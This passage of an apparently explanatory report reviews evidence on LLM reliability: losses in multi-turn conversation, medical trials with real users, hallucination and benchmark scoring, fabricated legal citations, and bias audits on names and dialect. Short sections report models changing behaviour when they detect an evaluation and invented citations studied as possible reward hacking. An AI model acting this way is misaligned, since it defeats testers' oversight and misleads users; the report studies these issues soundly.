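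Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, agree that performance drops in multi-turn conversation but dispute the earlier explanation. They attribute the drop to a mismatch between what the user means and how the model interprets the message, and their method for addressing the mismatch reduced the drop across several models. If they are right, a deployer might recover some performance without waiting for a more capable model.

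Laban and Hayashi think real conversations probably go worse than their simulations, because every simulated user eventually supplied all the information. This is plausible, but a real person may also notice a mistake and object, while the simulated users only supplied information.

Later tests of newer models have had mixed results. The closest replication, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (Handa and Azad, 2026), split 750 questions that require facts from several documents. It tested ten models with seven retrieval methods and scored answers from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with the correct one. Scores fell by an average of 5.1 points, or 11.7%, and unreliability rose by 47%. This drop is much smaller than the earlier 39%, but the tasks are different, so it does not show that models have improved.

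Models differ widely in how much performance they lose. Google's Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points, though its unreliability nearly doubled. OpenAI's 5.6 Luna, which had the highest scores overall, lost 5.4 points. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests whether personal assistants can use evidence from a user's history as a conversation develops. Performance fell by 3.4% for GPT-5, 11.8% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, and between 43.1% and more than 98% for five open models.

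Other tests still find large losses in strong models. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), accuracy fell by up to about 30%, relative to a single message, when simulated users revised their request or switched to another. On software tasks, GPT-5.1 often used up its 100 tool calls before finishing. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real threads of patients' questions, and GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second. Part of that drop may be due to harder follow-up questions, which can't be ruled out because the benchmark has no single-message version of the same task.

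In coding conversations, a later request can also break something that already worked. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six older models through eight turns on 542 tasks. Depending on the model, behaviour that had been correct broke in 40–73% of the tasks, and later turns rarely restored it.

Training can apparently remove much of the gap. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) gave one copy of a model the full task and trained a second copy, which received the task in pieces, to match the first copy's answers. Small models trained this way reached 92–100% of their single-message performance, so the loss does not seem to be a fixed limit of the technology. It is unclear whether the leading developers have made similar changes, and the newest OpenAI models in these tests predate GPT-6.2 Astra.

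### Real users

Members of the public don't follow a script as simulated users do. The best evidence on this difference is a randomised trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each. In the trial, 1,298 people in the United Kingdom each received one or two of the scenarios and were asked what care they would need, from self-care to an ambulance, and which conditions they had considered.

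Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
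| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The participants' own final answers were much worse. Those who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well on the level of care and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

Some of the loss occurred because participants didn't give the models the necessary facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the information, although seven of those participants added more later. The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

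After the models had answered, participants were also barely able to pick out the correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in the participants' final answers.

Two tests without human participants failed to predict these results. On relevant questions from a medical licensing exam, a model could score above 80% in areas where the people using it scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients, who named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to the real participants' scores for naming conditions.

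This last result also limits what a deployer can learn from simulations like Laban and Hayashi's. They can isolate a weakness in a model, but their estimates of its effect on real people may be badly wrong. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) warns that the records used to train a simulated user may affect both its behaviour and the conclusions researchers draw about the assistant.

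The trial is limited because its participants were all English speakers who were not ill or frightened, and its models date from 2024. Nobody appears to have repeated it with members of the public on 2026 models, and Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap.

In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a newer randomised trial of 68 students, 77.5% of diagnoses were correct with a model's help and 32.4% without it. Medical training probably helped the students decide what to tell the model and which suggestions to believe, but their cases also differed from the public's.

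Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation on safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six. This result is encouraging for a supervised clinic. The study had no comparison group, took place at one hospital and received funding from Google's parent company, so it cannot show whether the patients were better off.

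A chatbot that takes a patient's history may address the right weakness. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that tests of medical LLMs usually begin after someone has put the patient's problem into clear words, and so skip much of a doctor's work. It cites an older study in which doctors could reach the eventual diagnosis for 66 of 80 outpatients from the referral letter and the patient's history alone.

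### When a model recognises a test

Using test results to predict how a system will behave in use also assumes that it handles a request the same way in both settings. Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite earlier research showing that language models change their behaviour when they detect an evaluation. This can happen without anything like human suspicion if the outputs depend on cues found in tests but not in ordinary requests, such as lettered options or an unusually tidy medical history.

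This problem is harder to correct than a change in the language mix, where the association could reweight its results because the test contained questions in both languages. If every test question contains a telltale cue and no real question does, the test includes no examples of the behaviour the association wants to measure. More questions of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of how the system behaves in tests.

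The error could go in either direction, but the worrying case for safety is a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. A low rate of cheating on Gray Swan's scenarios would be weaker evidence of a low rate in real use if the model behaved this way. Testers can take questions from real logs and remove obvious signs of a test, then check the results against records of live use, as Transluce did with 8,600 coding sessions. Separately, test questions that have leaked into the training data can inflate scores.

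### Do scale, retrieval and tools solve the problem?

One reply is that much of this evidence concerns weak models used without retrieval or tools. Larger models are trained on more languages, subjects and phrasings, so fewer requests are new to them. Retrieval supplies recent facts, and tools can do calculations or look things up. On this view, distribution shift should shrink as developers improve the whole system.

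Larger models handle rewording better. When Laban and Hayashi listed the pieces of a task in one message, three of the smaller models kept 86–92% of their scores, and most of the larger ones kept more. Scale did not help in 2025 when the pieces were spread across a conversation, and strong and weak models alike lost 30–40%. Two reasoning models, which generate extra text to work through a problem before answering, did no better. Their replies were about a third longer than the other models', and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

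A model whose score drops more during a conversation can still score higher than another. On *ThReadMed-QA*, GPT-4o lost 8.0 points after the opening question, about half as many as GPT-5, but its score of 50.2 was still lower than GPT-5's. A deployer choosing between them should care more about the score in long conversations than about the size of the drop.

Retrieval raises accuracy, but splitting a question still lowers it. In Handa and Azad's study, splitting lowered the score by 17% without retrieval and by 11.7% with it. In points, the loss grew from 4.0 to 5.1 because retrieval had raised the starting score. Retrieval also introduces a weakness, since a rephrased question may bring back different documents. When a single message listed the clues in conversational wording, a standard keyword search found 18.6% of the necessary passages, down from 45.6%.

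Even when the system had retrieved every necessary passage, its answers scored 11.6 points lower in split conversations. Repeating the user's earlier messages helped, and it fully restored performance for retrieval methods that first use a model to pick out names or keywords. The association could add this repetition without retraining anything.

The evidence for tools is weaker. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, losses were especially large on search and software tasks, although the longer conversations allowed more tool calls in total. Handa and Azad found that letting the model plan its own searches cut the loss to about 2 points, but this method had the second-lowest overall scores of the retrieval methods they tested.

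There is little sign so far that any of these improvements closes the gap for untrained users. In Bean and colleagues' trial, Command R+ searched the web, but its users did no better than the control group. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search* (2026), 156 people looked for live events with a retrieval chatbot running on gpt-4.1-mini, gpt-5.2 or gpt-5.4, chosen at random. Their satisfaction and search time did not differ significantly between the models. However, a sample that small could miss a modest benefit, and finding live events is an easier task than judging symptoms.

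A deployer can measure this gap without access to the weights or training data. The housing association could ask a few dozen tenants to use the assistant in their own languages, over as many messages as they like, then record how much notice each would give a lodger.

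## Why do models state false things confidently?

The housing association's assistant gave the tenant a wrong notice period in the same tone as its correct answers. Distribution shift can explain why a system gets a question wrong, but not why it answers at all when it could say "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pre-training produces false statements about rare facts, and that developers then judge models by tests that reward guessing. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

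### Rare facts in pre-training

In pre-training, a model learns that a date usually follows the words "was born on". It can also learn Einstein's birthday, which many pages repeat. But if someone's birthday appears in a single obituary, or nowhere, the model can't infer it from the rest of the text. It spreads its probability over many plausible dates, and the system picks one. The resulting sentence is as fluent as one about Einstein, because the model learned the wording from many sentences about other people.

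A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no false statements, but it would predict ordinary text very badly, so pre-training moves the weights away from that behaviour.

Kalai and colleagues make the argument precise by comparing generation with an easier task, sorting plausible statements into valid ones and errors. Their test set is half valid statements and half errors. They use the language model as a sorter by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. They then prove that:

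generation error ≥ 2 × sorting error − *V*/*E* − *δ*

Here *V* and *E* are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. Calibration is measured by *δ*, the gap between how often the model generates statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in the training data. For birthdays, both subtracted terms are small, because each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one and pre-training tends to shrink *δ*. If a model sorts a group of birthdays no better than a coin toss, its sorting error is 0.5, so nearly all the birthdays it generates for that group will be false.

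Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such facts are by adapting a method of Alan Turing's, which uses the number of items that appear once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, which appear many times in the data.

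The proof assumes training data without errors, so models trained on real web text could make more false statements. It also covers only pre-trained models. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise output "I don't know" would never hallucinate, so later training could in principle remove the problem.

### How scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's main tests discourage developers from removing models' tendency to state false things confidently. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score that answer lower than one with factual errors.

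Let *p* be the probability that a model's best guess is right. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer costs nothing, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero. A guess with a 1% chance of being right is therefore still worth making. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold chosen by the tester. The expected score for guessing becomes:

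*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

A guess scores above zero on average only when *p*, its chance of being right, is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A guess with a 60% chance of being right then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so abstaining is better. With an 80% chance, it scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so guessing is better.

The choice of scoring method can reverse a ranking of models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors. If a correct answer earned one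 point and an error lost one, GPT-5-mini would rank first, scoring −4.8 per 100 questions to o4-mini's −56.2.

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the established benchmarks so that each question includes the penalty for a wrong answer. They think a separate hallucination test would help less because developers would still choose models by the main leaderboards.

### Objections

Nobody has shown that leaderboard scoring causes the hallucinations users encounter. Santosh Vempala, who worked on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, called the original work "entirely theoretical" in a talk on the paper. The experiments in the 2026 version changed prompts and scoring but did not retrain any model.

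*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) comes closer to a test by comparing open models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On 900 questions about court cases and scientific papers, the rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. This fits the idea that post-training rewards answers that look well supported. But the rise was not steepest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, as Naboulsi had predicted it would be. The models may simply have learned to follow instructions, including instructions to supply a source. Naboulsi answers the title's question with "possibly, but not proven".

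Human ratings, like benchmarks, may give models an incentive to sound confident. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones, and that training on their ratings passes this preference on to models. Changing the leaderboards would not remove this preference.

A deeper objection is that a model may be unable to tell when to abstain. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that a transformer has no mechanism for detecting when its output has no factual basis, so it produces "I don't know" as it would any other learned phrase. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) makes a narrower case, citing evidence that a model's internal states often lack the information needed to separate right answers from wrong ones, and that some errors come with high internal confidence.

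At least some models seem able to tell, in part, when they are wrong. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), researchers trained the small model Qwen3-8B with a reward that scored an admission of uncertainty as highly as a correct answer. The model then abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one test, while its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. Abstaining at random would have removed about 55% of its correct answers, so the model must have had some usable signal of when it was likely to be wrong. Such a signal can still miss many errors.

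Rarity also doesn't explain why models often invent books and articles, a well-known kind of hallucination. The titles of real ones tend to appear in many places, such as reference lists and authors' web pages. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

### Error rates in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests factual recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. A model's score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 models scored above zero at launch, and that the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13.

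By December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the improvement is probably larger than the change in scores.

Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy of 79% and net score of 67 imply that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which divides wrong answers by all the questions a model did not answer correctly. For Claude Fable 5.2, this is 12/21, or about 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest published rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests a very small model, is third, at 8%. A model can get a low rate even if it answers few questions correctly, as long as it declines nearly all the others.

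| Error rate | System | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| About 12% | Claude Fable 5.2 | All AA-Omniscience questions |
| About 57% | Claude Fable 5.2 | AA-Omniscience questions it did not answer correctly |
| 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon | AA-Omniscience questions it did not answer correctly |
| 20.8% | GPT-5-mini | All SimpleQA questions |
| 56.7% | Open models after post-training | Naboulsi's questions about sources |

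Readers can't rank these systems from the table because the denominators and the difficulty of the questions differ. A third of Naboulsi's questions have no correct citation, so any source a model gives for them is invented.

All these tests mainly measure recall, in which a model answers from its weights. A different error occurs when a system is given the right document and misreports it, as the housing association's assistant did with the handbook. A high recall score does not rule out this error. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) nevertheless lists AA-Omniscience under the same heading as the HHEM leaderboard, which checks summaries against their source documents.

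Artificial Analysis also runs a legal test of 120 private tasks, checking finished work against the documents supplied. Work with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. That rule is sensible for buyers, but the score also reflects other faults, so it cannot be used as a hallucination rate.

### Invented citations in court

Court filings are a good place to observe hallucinations because an opposing party has a reason to check them. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, lists cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-hallucinated material. It held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it held 2,184, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

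Vaquill counted 885 US entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Only 116 of the 587 record a professional sanction. Another count found sums of money in 158 entries. The median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204.38, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. These sums include awards of legal fees as well as fines.

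In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), ChatGPT invented at least six court decisions, complete with quotations, and lawyers cited them in a filing without checking that they existed. The fake decisions reached the court only because both the model and the lawyers failed. When the judge and the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty, largely because of this later conduct.

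Courts have since punished evasion too. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), a federal appeals court fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It wrote that the penalties might have been lighter if the lawyers had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they corrected the filing.

Checking that a cited case exists doesn't show that a brief describes it accurately. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who corrected a brief by removing the quotation marks from invented quotations but left in the false descriptions of the cases.

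Like other incident records, the database can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings passed unchallenged. The rise in recorded cases since 2023 could reflect wider use of AI, greater suspicion among judges, or more carelessness. Given the recall scores, models are unlikely to have become less accurate.

### Retrieval, citations and abstention

Retrieval supplies rare facts that a model's weights lack, and many studies have found that it reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it. A 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that legal research tools with retrieval still hallucinated at rates of 17–33%. Those products may have improved since, but in *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer whose filing contained errors admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from Thomson Reuters, which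 owns the legal research service Westlaw. Kalai and colleagues add that when a search finds nothing useful, scoring based only on accuracy still rewards guessing.

Citations help if they lead the reader to a real passage that supports the claim, but asking a model to supply them from memory can increase fabrication. Naboulsi kept each model fixed and changed only the prompt. A request for citations sharply raised fabrication in post-trained models, and the effect was 47.8 percentage points larger than in models with only pre-training. Asking for a longer answer had a much smaller effect. These were open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, so the leading commercial systems may behave differently. A deployer can reduce the risk by having its software link to passages the system has retrieved, though someone must still read them.

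Abstaining can prevent wrong guesses, but it also loses some correct answers. Kalai and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA by having models answer each question twice, compare the two answers, and abstain if they disagreed. Their scores imply that Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9% of questions, while its right answers fell from 71% to 61%. For Claude Opus 4.5, wrong answers fell from about 30% to 20% and right answers from 37% to 34%. The method doesn't catch errors that a model repeats in both answers.

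Losing ten points of accuracy may be acceptable for a question about a notice period, because a tenant who gets no answer can open the handbook or telephone the office. A deployer can also set a confidence threshold in its system prompt. If the association thinks one wrong answer does as much harm as nine right answers do good, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested in February 2026 abstained more often as the stated penalty rose. But when the penalty was three or nine points per error, all four still guessed so often that they scored below zero, worse than if they had refused every question.

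## Do models treat groups of people differently?

The errors described so far can affect any user. A system can also treat some groups worse than others, which researchers usually call bias. Bias is hard to notice in a single conversation because each answer may look acceptable until someone compares it with the answer another person received.

### Two kinds of harm

Allocational harm occurs when a system gives groups unequal access to jobs, money, services or other resources. A model that ranked applicants for a housing association's flat would cause this harm if it ranked people with Arabic names lower. Representational harm occurs when a system demeans a group, stereotypes it or fails to recognise that it exists. A story generator that usually made its villains Arab would cause representational harm even if it didn't affect anyone's access to resources.

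*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language software. Many never explained which behaviour was harmful, to whom or why. Thirty gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Others measured stereotypes and assumed that unfair decisions would follow.

The criticism seems to have had little effect. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers from about ten years of research and found that 155 had no working definition of bias. About 80% studied gender and 30% studied race or ethnicity. Only 20 papers recommended ways to apply their findings to real systems. Readers can therefore learn little from a bias score unless they know which groups the researchers compared and what the disadvantaged group stood to lose.

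### How bias gets into a system

Much of the research concerns African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. Training data contains little of it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites earlier work that found it in 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. The automated filters that developers use to remove toxic or low-quality text also remove a disproportionate amount of the dialect. Some of the African American English on the web is parody by people mocking its speakers.

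Human feedback can add to the problem. Developers often train a reward model on people's preferences, then use its scores to train the main model. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on African American English than on mainstream English. The reward models also often scored text in the dialect lower, which would tend to push the main model away from it.

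The deployer's prompt also affects how models treat different groups. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate salaries, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert. Changing the role widened the gap between men's and women's estimated salaries in some models and narrowed it in others.

The effect of a biased output also depends on how the deployer uses it. A slight difference in scores may not matter if an employer interviews half the applicants, but it can decide who gets an interview if the employer sees only the top five of 500. Adding a human reviewer may not remove the bias. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model's biased recommendations changed reviewers' decisions.

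### The correspondence test

In a correspondence test, researchers submit two applications that differ only in a name or other group marker. Economists developed the method to test human employers. In a 2004 American experiment, applications with typically White names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the same kind of test on 14 models. They built 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for real job advertisements and asked each model to answer yes or no to a telephone interview. Only the pairs with different answers affect the result. With GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, the White-named candidate alone got a yes in 953 pairs and the Black-named candidate alone in 443. The gap is:

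(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1%

This is slightly larger than the 1.6-point gap that a later field experiment found among human recruiters at 108 large American companies.

Because everything else in the pair is identical, a consistent gap must come from the marker. The marker's meaning is less clear, since a name can suggest class, education or citizenship as well as race. The test also does not show whether the job requirements are fair.

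### The selection-rate ratio

An employer's real applicants do not come in matched pairs, so auditors often compare the share of each group that passes. If a screening tool passes 35% of one group and 50% of another, the ratio is:

35% / 50% = 0.70

US enforcement agencies have generally treated a ratio below four-fifths as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. This tool would not meet that guideline.

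The ratio does not show why the rates differ. Suppose the job requires a licence held by 50% of one group and 35% of the other. A tool that checked only for the licence would produce a ratio of 0.70 without any information about group membership. Someone would still have to ask whether the job really needs the licence.

The ratio also does not show whether chance could explain the difference. If 7 of 20 people in one group pass and 10 of 20 in another, the ratio is 0.70. It is also 0.70 if 3,500 of 10,000 pass in one group and 5,000 of 10,000 in the other, but only the larger sample is strong evidence of a real difference.

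The ratio also depends heavily on how many people pass overall. In the 2004 experiment, the gap was about 3.2 percentage points, but few applicants of either group got callbacks, so the ratio was only about 0.67. If 50% of applicants with White-sounding names had got callbacks and the gap had still been 3.2 points, the ratio would have been 46.8/50, or 0.94, well above the guideline, even though the same number of people per hundred would have lost out.

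### Dialect

A model can treat names equally and still respond differently to people depending on how they write. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models tweets in African American English and in Standard American English, using prompts that never mentioned race. The tweets included 2,019 pairs with the same meaning. In one pair, one tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and the other began "I am so happy".

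In one study, language models judged invented trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. They convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used Standard American English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of defendants who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used Standard American English. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Tests with Appalachian English and with deliberately garbled text suggested that a general penalty for non-standard writing could not explain the results.

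Courts do not decide cases this way, so these percentages do not predict real verdicts. The models were also old, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. But *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) found a similar pattern in 19 later models, including GPT-5. All 19 rated a self-introduction as less professional, and its writer as less hireable, when it was in African American English rather than Standard American English.

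In a separate experiment with names, the same 19 models rated people with Black names as *more* hireable than people with White names. Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias auditors could most easily spot and left the dialect bias largely alone. This is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can check how they trained the models.

The dialect test used only 15 pairs of introductions, which Törnberg constructed from a list of grammatical features. Many speakers of the dialect would use standard English in a job application, so the disadvantage would probably matter most where a system reads informal writing, such as chat messages or social media posts.

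### Hidden associations

*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapts a psychological test to look for stereotypes that direct questions miss. A typical prompt lists words about home and work and asks the model to write "Julia" or "Ben" beside each. The score is the share of home words paired with Julia, plus the share of work words paired with Ben, minus 1. A perfectly stereotyped answer scores 1 and an even split scores 0.

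For 98% of the ambiguous questions in a standard bias test, GPT-4 correctly answered that it lacked enough information. Yet when Bai and colleagues asked it to pair words with "black" or "white", one typical answer matched all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black". Across eight models, they found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

Part of this association may arise because "dark" and "black" often have negative meanings in English that are unrelated to race. The association was weaker when the test used African names. Bai and colleagues therefore also tested decisions. When GPT-4 had to assign an executive job and a secretarial job to a Black and a White candidate, it was more likely to give the White candidate the executive job. This is closer to a real harm, but the prompt forced the model to treat the two candidates differently, whereas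 a recruiter could shortlist both for the executive job.

The associations persist in some newer models. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (2026) reports an average score of 0.38 on a medical version of the test, with the highest scores for race.

### Why hiring studies disagree

Some recent hiring studies have found preferences in opposite directions, and others have found none. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), one of the most careful, tested five models from 2026 on job applications, loans and medical triage.

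| Study | Models | What differed | Output | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Name | Interview, yes or no | White names, by 2.12 points |
| Gao and colleagues | 13 models from 2024–26 | Name | Interview, yes or no | Black names by up to 3.01 points, or no significant gap |
| Törnberg | 19 models | Name | "Hireable", yes or no | Black names, by 3.1 points on average |
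| Törnberg | The same 19 models | Dialect | "Hireable", yes or no | Standard American English, by 30.5 points on average |
| Keita and colleagues | 5 mostly older models | Name, title, pronouns and descriptive words | Salary estimate | Men, by 0.98–2.82% |
| Roy and colleagues | 4 models | Name | Six formats, including scores and rankings | Little or no difference |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5 models | Name | Rating, yes or no, or ranking | No difference that survived statistical correction |

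Some of these results are compatible because they concern different tasks. In Gao and colleagues' study, a DeepSeek model offered interviews to women more often than to men, by 2.12 points. In Keita and colleagues' study, a DeepSeek model estimated higher salaries for men. An employer that used such a model for both tasks could interview more women and then offer them less money. An audit of the interviews alone would not detect the lower salary offers.

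How a résumé signals gender also affects the result. Keita and colleagues gave their female candidates words such as "understanding" and their male candidates words such as "technical", to imitate how people often describe women and men. They ran a smaller test on 300 résumés to separate the effect of these words from that of names, titles and pronouns. With identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate in three of four models in the recruiter role, but in only one of four in the expert role. The male-coded words raised it in every case. Some of that effect may not be bias, since "technical lead" could describe a real qualification.

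Results also differ between older and newer models. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 favoured White names by 2.12 points, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested venture-funding decisions over 13 months and found that the pattern of bias changed significantly in a model whose identifier stayed the same. New York City, however, accepts one audit of a hiring tool for up to a year.

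The one-word answers in Gao and colleagues' study may also be a poor guide to a real recruitment system, because realistic detail can change how a model treats candidates. Keita and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic details about the job. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

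A model may also detect that it is being tested for bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four identical applications under different names, all four received equal ranks. When the models were asked later what the request was for, their answers usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. But the models also gave equal ranks to candidates who differed only in a hobby, so the ties may just be the right answer for identical applicants. The researchers then hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. The models mentioned a fairness test unprompted only 2% of the time, and the researchers still found no significant racial gap.

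The clearest effect in the study came from the order of the list. Candidates at the top gained an average of 0.11 places, at least as much as the estimated effect for any racial group. Roy and colleagues also found that order affected which of two résumés a model chose. An employer can reduce this problem by running the model several times and shuffling the list each time.

The studies of names disagree less than they first appear to, since only two of Gao and colleagues' 13 newer models had a significant gap larger than 1.1 points. The studies suggest that the old disadvantage for Black names has largely disappeared from simple screening tests, and that some models now slightly favor them. Even a one-point gap affects 1,000 people in every 100,000. For hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a racial penalty of the size reported in earlier research, but their test was not sensitive enough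 to do so for rankings in lending and triage.

Most of this evidence concerns American groups. Roy and colleagues also tested Indian surnames associated with protected castes and again found little or no bias, but they cite another study in which models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often.

### Images

Image generators need a different test because the group usually appears in the output. A researcher asks for many pictures of "a judge" and counts how many show each group. Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023) reported that about 3% of the judges drawn by Stable Diffusion were women, compared with 34% of judges in the United States. This is a representational harm that exaggerates an existing imbalance. Newer generators may behave differently.

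The right share is harder to determine. A generator could match the 34%, show equal numbers of women and men, or use figures from the user's own country. Adding variety could also go wrong, as Google discovered in February 2024. It had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, and the system produced pictures of Second World War German soldiers who were Black or Asian. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people while it worked on the problem.

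### Which standard of fairness?

A standard of equal treatment requires that changing the name on a résumé not change the result. Gao and colleagues apply this standard when they object to a preference for either White or Black names. A standard of equal outcomes instead requires that groups pass at similar rates.

The licence example shows that treating individuals equally can conflict with equal outcomes for groups. A tool that passes everyone with a licence treats individuals equally but passes 50% of one group and 35% of the other. To equalise the rates, the employer would have to drop the requirement or apply it differently to each group. No measurement of the model will settle whether the employer should do so. People who favour equal outcomes can argue that past discrimination may explain why fewer people in one group hold the licence, while their opponents can argue that an individual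 applicant should not lose a job to correct a difference they did not cause.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that fairness sometimes requires a system to recognise differences between groups. For example, compulsory military service in the United States applies to men and not to women, so a model that gave both the same answer would be wrong. The researchers tested ten models on 16,000 questions and found that the ability to recognise such differences was distinct from other kinds of fairness. Some existing methods for reducing bias may weaken it. Google's pictures of German soldiers are an example of the same problem.

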